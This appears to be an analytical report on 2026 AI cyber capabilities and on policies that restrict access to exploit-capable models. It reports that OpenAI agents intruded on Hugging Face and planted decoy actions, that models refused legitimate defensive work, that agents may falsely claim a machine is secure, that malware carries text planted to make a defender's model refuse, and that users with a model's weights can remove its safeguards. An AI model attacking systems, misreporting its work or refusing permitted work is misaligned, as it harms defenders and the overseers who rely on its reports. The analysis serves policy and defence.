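Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. If all the attempts were independent, the results would be compatible with anything from a three-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a six-point lead for Mythos Preview. The uncertainty is greater than that because ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws, so 410 attempts presumably means ten at each, and a model that can exploit a flaw once can probably do it again. The 50 successes might come from 30 different flaws or from as few as five.

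All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in Chrome's V8 engine. A good result there is impressive because Google defends V8 carefully, but it is little evidence of how well the model would exploit pump controllers or print servers. ExploitBench also doesn't require the model to choose a victim, move through a network or avoid an alert security team. The gap on Irregular's scenarios suggests that GLM-5.3 still needs to improve most at these other parts of an attack.

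Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular found code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful vulnerability-finding runs it examined. A model that remembers a program's source code may do better on old flaws in it than on new ones. But memory can't account for everything GLM-5.3 did. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit in about a day, with less than an hour of human attention. Epoch's experiment also turned up an unpublished flaw in Firefox.

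The benchmark shows that a freely available model can write complete exploits for well-defended software at roughly the rate that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, though it does not prove that the two models are equally capable. An attacker needs only the freely available model to start, and Fasano and colleagues also found that people with its weights can remove its safeguards.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in publishing these results. It sells closed models that compete with free ones, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was considering a stock-market listing. It also used the results to argue that governments should test such models. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison, because Anthropic decides who may use Mythos Preview. However, the results are poor advertising for Anthropic, since it reported that a free model had nearly matched its most famous restricted one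 in under five months.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated from a combination of tests that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Kumari notes that the American models in that comparison included some that only vetted users could access. The assessment is useful because CAISI has no product to sell, though the agency belongs to a government that competes with China.

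Epoch's index gives a lag of six to seven months, according to Barry, which is longer than CAISI's four. Counting back four months from GLM-5.3 leads to Mythos Preview, released in April, so on CAISI's estimate attackers had an approximate substitute for it by the end of August. On Epoch's estimate they did not yet have one, because the longer lag leads back to roughly February, the time of Opus 4.6. Both estimates combine many tests into one number, so the rank of a model that is good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them depends on how much weight each skill gets. Anthropic's direct comparison is a better guide to exploit writing, and it supports the earlier date.

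### The forecasts of May and June

In May 2026, Palo Alto Networks estimated that defenders had three to five months to prepare, or until sometime between August and October. The weights of GLM-5.3 were released near the start of that range. The forecast was good, even though it came from a company that benefits when customers hurry to buy security products.

In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that organisations had only months. They were also right, but "months" was vague enough to fit almost any outcome short of a year.

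Simple arithmetic would have done about as well. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to 7 April gives a range from 7 August to 7 November. Even Epoch's longer lag would put an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview in October or early November. AISI had good reasons not to make this forecast, and one success doesn't prove that the next jump in capability will spread at the same speed. Still, someone planning repairs should work with the short end of the range, because preparing too early does much less harm than finding out that attackers already have the capability.

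These forecasts were more accurate about when the capability would spread than about what attackers would do with it. By mid-November, Google had seen only one fully autonomous attack program. Attackers need time to build tools around a new model, which gives defenders some extra weeks, though nobody can guarantee how many.

### Whether five months is worth having

The main argument for the delay is that it held back opportunistic attackers. From June they could hack with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model about as good as Opus 4.6, but for another two and a half months restriction kept them from getting a model that could write difficult exploits with any regularity. There are many more opportunists than state agencies, and schools, clinics and small firms have little protection against them. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, opportunists would have had it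 while the chosen vendors were still reading their first reports.

The delay also gave vendors and their customers time to prepare. A browser maker can find a flaw, fix it and deliver the update well within 143 days. Many large organisations install updates so slowly that much of their software would still have been unpatched after 143 days, even if the patch had existed on the first day. They could at least take exposed servers off the public internet.

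One argument against restriction is that it works least well against the attackers who could do the most harm. A state that wants to damage a power grid can steal a model, build one or rely on its own staff. It may also get a domestic company's model before the public does. Nobody outside the state's own agencies knows whether it had to wait 143 days for a model like Mythos Preview, or whether it had to wait at all.

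This objection is strong against anyone who presents restriction as a defence against hostile states, but the delay still has some value. Even a state has a limited number of skilled hackers, and a model that does their work lets it attack more targets. If restriction makes the state spend months on a substitute, its victims benefit somewhat. Hospitals also have good reason to care about ordinary criminals, whether or not restriction would stop a foreign intelligence service.

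Restriction loses most of its value for a given model once a substitute is freely available. After August, keeping Mythos Preview from the public denied attackers much less than it had in April. Anthropic opened some newer Mythos models to many more applicants on 6 October, 39 days after the weights of GLM-5.3 were due. The same reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-6 Cyber, because no open-weight model is known to match it. Each jump in capability starts a new period, perhaps four to seven months long, in which restriction can keep that capability from attackers. Defenders who spent the last period triaging reports begin the next with old flaws still to fix.

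## What restriction costs the defenders left out

Keeping GPT-6 Cyber from the public denies attackers a model they can't yet replace, but it also denies that model to every defender OpenAI hasn't approved. Those defenders may lack access to the best model, the model they do have may refuse legitimate work, or they may have to wait for approval when a delay would do the most harm.

Restricting access most hurts defenders who could have used the model well. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting protects companies that can afford the contracts but leaves independent maintainers "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". A small firm or a hospital usually loses less from its own lack of access, because it has nobody to run such a model, but it suffers when its software suppliers are left out.

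Access can also disappear without warning, which particularly worries organisations outside the United States. The security training organisation SANS reports that Anthropic's two most capable models went offline worldwide overnight in June 2026 and came back less than three weeks later. Alias Robotics' *What Recent Events Reveal About AI Dependency in Cybersecurity* concludes that Europeans need AI on their own premises. Alias Robotics is a vendor with an interest in that conclusion, but a team that relied on those models still had to find an alternative that day.

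Refusals affect anyone whose work looks like an attack, including paying customers. Malware analysts, for example, take hostile programs apart to see how they work. According to LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité*, one analyst, Sergei of Open Analysis Labs, tried the open-weight Kimi K3 on this task and said it made him wonder why he was paying Anthropic. This is only one analyst's opinion, but the article also suggests that recent versions of Claude Opus have become more restrictive for such work.

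Slow approval mostly hurts organisations that discover during an emergency that they need a less restricted model. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier would have been too slow to stop the PaperCut attacker, who took over whole networks within hours. Approval could still have helped with the clean-up.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The best-known example of these costs comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked between 9 and 13 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a server for processing uploads. The agents then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

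Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring eventually flagged the intrusion. By then the agents had left a log of more than 17,000 actions, and the team had to find out which credentials the agents had touched and which actions were decoys. Reading the log by hand was impractical, so the team sent the material to frontier models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code.

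The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. They used it to do in hours what would usually have taken days. The attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, also stayed inside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the providers at first. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the company's detailed timeline of 27 July identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the models treated analysing an exploit like launching one.

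The delay caused by the refusals is much harder to estimate. *The safety penalty*, an essay by the security-research group Cisco Talos, claims that switching models delayed the response but gives no figure. If the team had GLM-5.2 running within an hour, the refusals delayed it by about an hour. A company without that alternative might have lost days reading the log by hand. Some of the lost time also had nothing to do with refusals. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had raised signals during the attack, noze notes, but nobody had put them together.

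No one gave the same log to a restricted model and to GLM-5.2 under the same conditions. A less restricted Claude model might have been faster or caught something that GLM-5.2 missed. Commey also points out that the attack came from an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards. The case therefore doesn't show that ordinary customer access caused the break-in, or that publishing more models would have prevented it.

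Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones", as quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The case supports the need for open models, but hardly the need for more powerful ones. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Mythos Preview, but Hugging Face needed a model that would read the log, and a fairly ordinary one was enough. The company's own disclosure was more cautious, and added that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

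By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. That was eight days after the attack ended.

### How often models refuse defensive work

An incident responder and an attacker can submit the same exploit, and a filter that checks only the exploit can't distinguish between them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls this the asymmetry problem, using Hugging Face's phrase. Such a filter must either let some attackers through or block some defenders.

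Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse to help real defenders. They took 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all the prompts were legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. The researchers used text patterns to detect refusals, and counted vague answers that avoided the details as refusals.

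On that measure, the models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing settings to make a machine harder to attack), 34.3% of those about malware and 18.9% of those about incident response, but none of those about reading logs. Hugging Face's log presumably fared worse because it was full of working attack code.

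Surprisingly, the models refused more often when students said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. But when the researchers removed the claim and left the task unchanged, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have made refusals more likely.

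Some of the paper's other numbers are weaker than they look. Prompts that contained both a claim of authorisation and a word such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 50% of the time, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of them. The headline finding, that prompts with such words drew 2.7 times as many refusals, compares about 120 prompts with the rest of the dataset. The paper calls the two groups equivalent in meaning, but students who write "payload" probably want different things from students who don't.

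Distrusting a user's claim of authorisation can be reasonable. CNA reports that criminals in recent attacks have told models they were doing defensive work. If attackers make this claim more often than defenders do, it is evidence that the user is an attacker. A verified account avoids this problem because the developer has checked the user before the conversation starts.

Newer models still refuse a lot of security work, though how much depends heavily on the developer. *MobileCybench* (September 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can discover vulnerabilities, recorded how many runs the provider's safeguards interrupted.

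| Model | Software running the model | Runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 42 of 99 (42.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 24 of 96 (25.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 0 of 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCode | 0 of 86 |
| GLM-5.2 | OpenCode | 0 of 99 |

The two Claude models ran in the same software, so the rise from 25% to 42% probably reflects tighter safeguards on the newer model. Opus 5 still triggered the flaw in seven of the 42 runs that had a refusal. The comparison between developers is less reliable because the OpenAI models and GLM-5.2 ran in different software, which doesn't report blocks in the same way.

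Another test from this summer gives reason to doubt that OpenAI's models are so permissive in general. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in locked-down computer environments, counted 43 safety interventions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39 for Opus 5. Opus 5 had the most interventions that ended a trial. When Opus 5 refuses on safety grounds, its message refers the user to Anthropic's verification programme. That helps a researcher who has a week to spare, but someone in the middle of an incident would have to wait for verification before getting help.

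*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five, too few runs to estimate the true rate reliably. The larger problem was that the general models tested found only 4–8% of the known flaws, or 10–19% with professional security tools. Lifting the refusals would not have fixed that. The paper argues for building specialised security models, a conclusion that fits its results better than blaming filters would.

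Refusals may matter more as defenders hand whole tasks to agents. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. An agent, Campbell and colleagues warn, might fail silently and report that it has secured a machine when it hasn't. Attackers also exploit refusals, according to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, with some now putting text into malware that is meant to make a defender's model refuse to analyse it. WWT is a technology consultancy with services to sell, but the trick takes little effort and the claim is plausible.

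### Whether restriction delays defenders more than attackers

Some critics conclude that restricting access favors attackers. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". Commey gives the fullest version of this argument, which has three premises.

One claim is that sophisticated attackers can get a substitute for a restricted model. For writing exploits, this claim was doubtful in April but has been much easier to defend since the release of GLM-5.3.

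Another premise is that many defenders lack these routes or take longer to use them. A hospital can't steal a model or buy access from a criminal reseller. It can download an open-weight model as soon as an attacker can, but it may not be able to run it. Moonshot AI, for example, recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3. Even with the hardware, the hospital needs someone to install the model and managers who will approve it. Hugging Face already had what it needed because hosting such models is its business. It got a substitute almost at once, so its experience is poor evidence for this premise.

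The remaining premise is that the excluded defenders would have used the model to improve security. This is plausible for a maintainer who knows the code and can release a fix, but much less plausible for a hospital that has not installed the fixes already available to it.

If all three premises hold, restriction delays some defenders longer than it delays sophisticated attackers. This does not mean the developer should release the model, because release would also help opportunistic attackers. Commey accepts this and adds that the argument reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do.

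The argument is therefore strongest when serious attackers already have the model and the excluded users could do a lot with it, and weakest when the model is new and much more capable than any freely available one. Critics who apply it to every restricted model, as Olejnik's wording encourages, need evidence about each model and the users excluded from it.

### A hospital and a maintainer

Supporters of restriction have several replies to the argument. The strength of those replies depends on whether the defender is, for example, a hospital with unpatched commercial software or a volunteer who receives reports generated by a model he can't use.

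Supporters of restriction can say that excluded users still receive the patches that chosen vendors write. This is true for the hospital, but the patches do no good until somebody installs them. Giving the hospital Mythos Preview in April would not have helped much either, because the hospital has neither the source code of its commercial software nor the right to change it. It lacks a technician with time to install patches, and restriction didn't cause that shortage.

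The maintainer has to write the patch himself. A report gives the location of the flaw and may include a suggested fix, but he can't use the model that found the flaw to test his own fix or to check for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. He has to use a weaker model or go back to the people who sent the report, who may have thousands of other reports to handle.

Another reply is that public models already find many flaws. This is a good answer when the maintainer only needs to find them. Stenberg's team at curl was fixing vulnerabilities at a record rate before Project Glasswing began. The answer is weaker when the maintainer wants to prove that a suspected flaw is dangerous. Restricted models have their largest advantage in writing exploits, which is also the work a filter is most likely to block.

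The hospital gains little from finding more flaws. It could use a public model to work out which servers to disconnect or how to change their settings until the patch is installed. The 2024 models in Campbell and colleagues' study refused this kind of work, called system hardening, more often than any other task. Current models may refuse it less often, but a hospital should check before it depends on one.

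The last reply is that access has widened. Individual maintainers have been able to apply for some Mythos models since 6 October, so exclusion now harms them much less. But they waited 182 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and by then attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about a month. For exploit writing, restriction had delayed maintainers longer than it delayed attackers, as the critics say. Maintainers could have downloaded GLM-5.3 themselves, or rented a machine to run it, though volunteers shouldn't have to pay for that. They also eventually got a newer and better model than the one they had been denied.

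Wider access does less for a hospital with nobody to use an account, unless it hires an approved security firm.

Restricting access in 2026 probably hurt capable maintainers more than it hurt hospitals. Hospitals may well have benefited overall, because they couldn't have used the model themselves and the restriction kept it from opportunistic attackers for several months.

### Models for emergencies

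Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run on their own hardware, and to vet it before an incident. This avoids refusals and keeps stolen credentials away from outside companies. But as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* points out, it also removes the provider's filters and central updates, so defenders have to handle filtering and updates themselves. The model may also be weaker, although GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face.

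Few hospitals could follow this advice alone. Cisco Talos suggests several cheaper arrangements. An organisation can run its chosen model on rented machines, but capacity without the provider's filters is often scarce. It can also keep using a frontier model for most tasks and install a gateway that detects refusals and passes those requests to a less restricted model. The gateway costs less, but someone has to make sure that both models interpret requests the same way. Organisations in the same sector, such as hospitals or banks, could also share the cost of a model, but they would have to agree on its rules, and they would all need it at the same time if the whole sector were attacked.

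For the most serious incidents, Commey suggests an emergency mode on hosted models. A provider would relax restrictions for identified responders on a single case. They would work in an isolated workspace, with logs that nobody could alter unnoticed and a review afterwards. This would let them use a frontier model without running one themselves.

The main danger is that an intruder who controls the hospital's email could ask for emergency access in its name. Commey therefore wants providers to test the scheme against stolen credentials. Registering named responders in advance and giving them hardware security keys would be safer still, because checking a stranger's identity during an emergency would be either too slow or too easy to fool.

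Faster verification would help the maintainer most. A two-day review is already short, and he lost far more time in the months before he could apply at all. Even two hours may be too long during incident response, so organisations need approval before an incident. WWT recommends applying to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes. For hospitals, it makes more sense to approve the firms they call in an emergency, since one firm can serve hundreds of hospitals.

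Developers could also make the filters better at assessing requests from unverified users. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how much a request would contribute to an attack, and how risky that attack is, against the request's value to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. It also considers technical difficulty. Explaining an exploit found in a victim's log would probably do well on this test, because the attacker who used it already has it and the victim needs to understand it. Other requests would stay ambiguous even with a better filter. The framework's example is a request to scan a private codebase for vulnerabilities, which could come from its owner or from someone who has just broken in.

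Nobody has good figures for how often these remedies would be needed. Commey's list of unmeasured quantities includes the chance that a provider blocks legitimate work and the time it takes to get an override. Security teams can still audit how often their own models refuse, as Talos advises. A hospital's security firm could do this in an afternoon by giving its model the log of an old attack.

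## What formal models say about the head start

Restricting an AI model helps only if defenders use the delay better than attackers do. Two decades ago, economists studied the simpler problem of how long someone who finds a single software flaw should keep it secret. Two studies from 2026 build on that work, replacing the secret flaw with a restricted AI model.

### Why a deadline can beat both extremes

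*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who acts for the public and a vendor who has to fix a flaw. The coordinator announces how long it will wait before publishing the flaw, and the vendor then decides when to release the patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, and many of the losses from an attack fall on its customers, so the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. The coordinator can get the patch released sooner by shortening the wait.

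An invented example shows why neither extreme does well. Suppose the vendor takes 30 days to patch a flaw that is already public if it drops all other work, 60 days if it has a 60-day deadline, and a year if it has no deadline. The table gives the expected number of days on which an attacker knows the flaw and no patch exists. It covers two values for the chance that an attacker rediscovers a secret flaw within a year, the older estimate of 5.7% and an illustrative 50%.

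| Policy | Patch released | Exposed days if rediscovery is 5.7% a year | Exposed days if rediscovery is 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Publish after 60 days | Day 60 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Keep the flaw secret | Day 365 | 10.5 | 102 |

For a secret flaw patched after t days, the figure is t − (1 − e^(−ht))/h, where h is the daily rate of rediscovery. The deadline does best in both columns. Secrecy is second best when attackers seldom rediscover flaws, but by far the worst policy when they often do. The table understates the harm of immediate publication, because a day on which every attacker knows a flaw is worse than a day on which one attacker does.

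In one extension of their model, Arora and colleagues show that a longer wait doesn't always lead to a better patch. In another, some users can protect themselves with a workaround, as PaperCut's customers could by blocking access from the internet, and the coordinator can then set a shorter deadline. But workarounds can also raise the total cost, because users who have one make matters worse for those who don't.

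The best deadline for a flaw depends on how hard it is to patch, how dangerous it is and what kind of people use the software, according to a later game-theoretic study by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, which Ozment (2005) summarises in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. When several vendors share a flaw, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will fix it. Users of the compression library could therefore be left exposed, because many companies' products contain its code.

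### Whether finding flaws makes anyone safer

All of this assumes that attackers would eventually have found the flaw themselves. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted it. He compared two costs. Public attacks, which begin once a flaw and its patch are out, cost C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, he can also exploit it in secret for a while, which costs a further C_priv. A researcher who discloses the flaw brings about C_pub for certain. One who stays silent brings about nothing unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, and then users suffer both costs. If p is the chance of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

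p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

This is a demanding condition, because p has to exceed 83% if secret attacks do a fifth as much harm as public ones, and 50% even if the two do equal harm.

To estimate p, Rescorla examined 1,391 vulnerabilities found between 1997 and 2002. If searching uses up the supply of flaws in a program, discoveries should slow as the program ages, but he found only weak signs of this. His data fitted a supply that halves in about two and a half years, but also one that doesn't shrink at all. If the supply were endless, two people would hardly ever find the same flaw, and disclosure would mainly tell attackers about flaws they didn't know.

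If the supply of flaws shrinks slowly, someone eventually finds each one, so keeping a flaw secret only delays the harm. Rescorla counted that delay as a benefit by discounting future losses at 3% to 12% a year. On his figures, disclosure is then worthwhile if secret attacks account for more than 11% of the total harm at the 3% rate, or 34% at the 12% rate.

Ozment answered with cleaner data from one version of the OpenBSD operating system, which suggested that it had fewer and fewer flaws left to find. He conceded that this was inconclusive, and a later analysis with more data found a slower decline. His stronger evidence came from Microsoft's patch announcements, which showed that different people often found the same flaw within a short time.

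AI has strengthened that reply, because people who run similar models over the same code often find the same bugs. Over three years, a 5.7% annual chance of rediscovery gives a total chance of 16%, far below Rescorla's threshold, while a 50% annual chance gives 88%, above even the 83% threshold. But AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, which raises C_pub and therefore the threshold. Rescorla's argument is therefore a poor reason to leave flaws in Firefox alone, since most users get the fix quickly. It is stronger for software whose owners may not install the fix for years.

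*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) reached a related result with a game between vendors, users and a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker needs few resources to search for zero-days. If searching takes many resources, the patch reveals a vulnerability that he lacked the resources to find himself.

### A game with three players

Landolt and colleagues start from Canann's result that if AI makes finding flaws almost effortless, attackers will attack whether or not anyone discloses a flaw, so keeping it secret protects little. A lab can still give defenders a better model than attackers have, and Landolt and colleagues ask how long it should do so.

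The game has three players: a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and decides when each of the other two gets its new model. The defender and attacker then compete over one to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds. In each round, a player tries one step on one flaw, and the chance of success depends on which model that player has.

The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, while the attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, which he can then use every week. Once a patch has shipped, an attacker who hasn't found the flaw can also try to work out an exploit from the patch.

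Each time the attacker uses an exploit, the defender loses one unit times the share of unpatched machines, and the attacker gains the same amount. After a patch ships, that share falls in a straight line to zero over nine rounds. The lab's payoff is the defender's result minus a small amount for the defender's effort and another 0.05 units for each round the lab keeps the new model from the attacker.

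The lab can release the model publicly, give defenders a head start of up to 48 rounds, or withhold the model, which leaves both players with the old one throughout. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last round to find each side's best play under every possible head start, then pick the policy with the highest payoff for the lab.

The chances of success for the two latest models in their study are as follows.

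| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Work out an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p rounds on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds, to get a working exploit. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 rounds, plus one to ship, or about 10.2 in all. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs about 11.7.

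The next table combines these times for a single flaw. Its figures are calculated from the rates in Landolt and colleagues' paper, which does not include such a table. The last column sums the unpatched share of machines over the weeks in which the attacker has an exploit, so one week with no machines patched counts as 1.

| Policy | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | Weeks of full exposure |
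|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Round 7.1 | Round 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Long defender-first window | Round 11.7 | Round 10.2 | 3.1 |
| Model withheld from both | Round 11.7 | Round 13.2 | 6.0 |

Under public release, the attacker has about three weeks before any patch exists, then opportunities that shrink over the next nine weeks. The restricted-access window puts the defender a week and a half ahead, which cuts the exposure by more than half. Some exposure remains because most machines are still unpatched when the attacker finishes. These figures don't account for luck, and an attacker who succeeds at every step on the first try will beat any defender.

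Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps, but this seems to be only part of the explanation, judging by their own rates. With GPT-4o, the oldest model they consider, the defender would have shipped a patch after about 35 rounds on average, while the attacker would have needed 39 to write an exploit. The attacker first leads with Claude Opus 4.5, and leads by more with Mythos Preview, because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rose proportionally more across the five models (from 4% to 26%) than the chance of writing a patch (from 9% to 31%). If future models improve most at patching, equal access could favour the defender again.

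### How far to trust a 24-week window

When the attacker and defender always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks in the game from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses hardly change, falling from 13.79 to 13.22 units. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides become more capable but the defender ends up about as well off as before.

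In the two-flaw game for the release of Mythos Preview, the lab does best with a window of 24 rounds, or 168 days. Attack frequency then falls from 0.34 to 0.27, and the defender is 3.48 units better off than under public release. Keeping the attacker on the old model throughout the game apparently raises this gain only to about 3.75 units, so most of the benefit comes within the first half-year.

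Landolt and colleagues also varied the success rates at random, 150 times for each of four successive model releases. A window was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the release, including 95% for Mythos Preview. The result is robust within the game, but the success rates are guesses. GPT-5.1 played a panel of five imaginary experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, it read benchmark results and estimated how often each step would succeed in a week. The random draws reflect how much the five disagreed, which is a poor measure of how wrong one language model might be in all five roles, so a window being best in 95% of draws does not justify 95% confidence in the policy.

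The length of the window is even less certain. With one flaw instead of two, the median best window is 12 rounds. The defender can work on only one flaw at a time, so a second flaw has to wait while he repairs the first. Real maintainers have received dozens or hundreds of reports, and Landolt and colleagues can't solve the game for that many because the number of possible situations grows too fast. A long queue might justify a much longer window, or it might leave so many flaws open at the end that the lab does better to release the model sooner. Landolt and colleagues claim only to have identified a good strategy, without a precise duration.

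Installation in the game is probably faster and more complete than in practice. The game's nine rounds come from a survey in which software companies took about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. But if installation proceeds at a constant rate over nine weeks, the average machine has the patch after four and a half weeks, so matching the survey's average would take 18 rounds. Everyone in the game also eventually installs the patch, unlike the PaperCut customers who had left flaws open since 2021.

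The game leaves out two things that matter more for the choice between restriction and patching. First, the attacker cannot get a comparable model elsewhere, so he keeps the old model until the lab gives him the new one. In reality, GLM-5.3 gave attackers something close to Mythos Preview in about the 21st week. That would have removed only the last few rounds of a 24-round window, which were worth the least, but a state that stole or built an equivalent model in the fifth week would have removed most of the benefit. Second, the game has a single defender, who always gets the model first, so it does not represent the maintainers left out of Project Glasswing.

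In Landolt and colleagues' model, the lab also can't release its AI with filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. They leave safeguards and differences among defenders to future work.

The sensitivity analysis measures how much the outcome changes when each of the five success rates changes, so it is useful even if the exact rates are wrong. The rates for testing and writing patches had the largest effect on both the attacker's success and the defender's losses. Exploit writing mattered most among the attacker's skills, and working out an exploit from a patch mattered least.

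Attackers still use patches. With two flaws in the model, patches were the source of up to 54% of exploits under some settings. Skill at turning patches into exploits matters little because an attacker who is bad at it can write one about as quickly for a flaw he has found himself. Exploits derived from patches disappear only when users finish installing a patch within about two weeks of its release, which is possible for browsers but not for most other software.

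### When attackers can get the capability elsewhere

Commey's model adds the danger that attackers obtain a comparable AI model elsewhere. As in Arora and colleagues' work, a protected period helps only if the defender finishes in time. A defender-first window gives a chosen defender a head start if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the AI model.

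Let m be the rate at which chosen defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which capable attackers obtain a substitute, and T the length of the window in years. The average time to deployment is then 1/m years and the average time to a substitute 1/s. The chance of a head start is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defender finishes before the attacker, given unlimited time. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes. Commey derives the formula by multiplying the chance that the defender deploys at each moment in the window by the chance that the attacker still has no substitute then, and adding up the results.

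Commey's baseline for m is 2.5, so deployment takes 4.8 months on average. His baseline for s is 0.95, so attackers take about a year on average to get a substitute. With a six-month window (T = 0.5), the chance of a head start is about 60%. If attackers need only four months on average to get a substitute (s = 3), the chance falls to 43%.

A longer window can't fix that. With s = 3, even a permanent window would give the defender only a 45% chance. In one of Commey's examples, on average, deployment takes two years and a substitute takes three months. A year of exclusive access then gives an 11% chance of a head start, and making the window permanent barely raises that chance.

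The formula assumes that a substitute is equally likely to turn up in any week, given that none has turned up so far. Theft might work like that, but new open-weight models follow a more regular schedule. If a substitute arrives after exactly five months, and the window lasts at least that long, the defender with m = 2.5 has a 65% chance of finishing first. If the arrival time instead follows the formula's assumption and averages five months, the same defender's chance is 47% with a six-month window. A developer that can predict its rivals' releases can therefore expect a window to help defenders more than the formula suggests, provided nobody steals the model.

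The result also describes one typical defender. The 4.8-month figure is pessimistic for a browser maker that controls its own updates, but it looks optimistic for the compression library, where deployment has to include the scanner's manufacturer and the hospital. Nobody has measured m or s for 2026, so the percentages are less reliable than the comparisons between them.

### Four policies, each best somewhere

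Commey also compares four ways of releasing a model, using a broader measure of welfare than the head start. Controlled access keeps the model on the developer's servers for approved users. With a defender-first window, the developer publishes the model's weights, with safeguards built in, when the window ends. In the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with hardly any. None of the four quite matches a public but filtered service such as Fable 5, which the developer can still monitor and withdraw.

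Sophisticated attackers, opportunists and defenders gain different amounts from a model's release. At Commey's baseline rates, after a year of restriction, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute for the model, and defenders have a 50% chance. Releasing the model would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers and 50 for defenders. Opportunists would gain even more because they can seldom get a substitute. A release can therefore increase total harm even if it narrows the gap between sophisticated attackers and defenders.

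The model weighs the benefits of broad use, such as privacy and competition, against the harm from this widening access and the permanent loss of control once people copy the weights. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
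| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The window is narrowly the best option at the baseline. Its optimal length there is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, partly because he had capped windows at two years.

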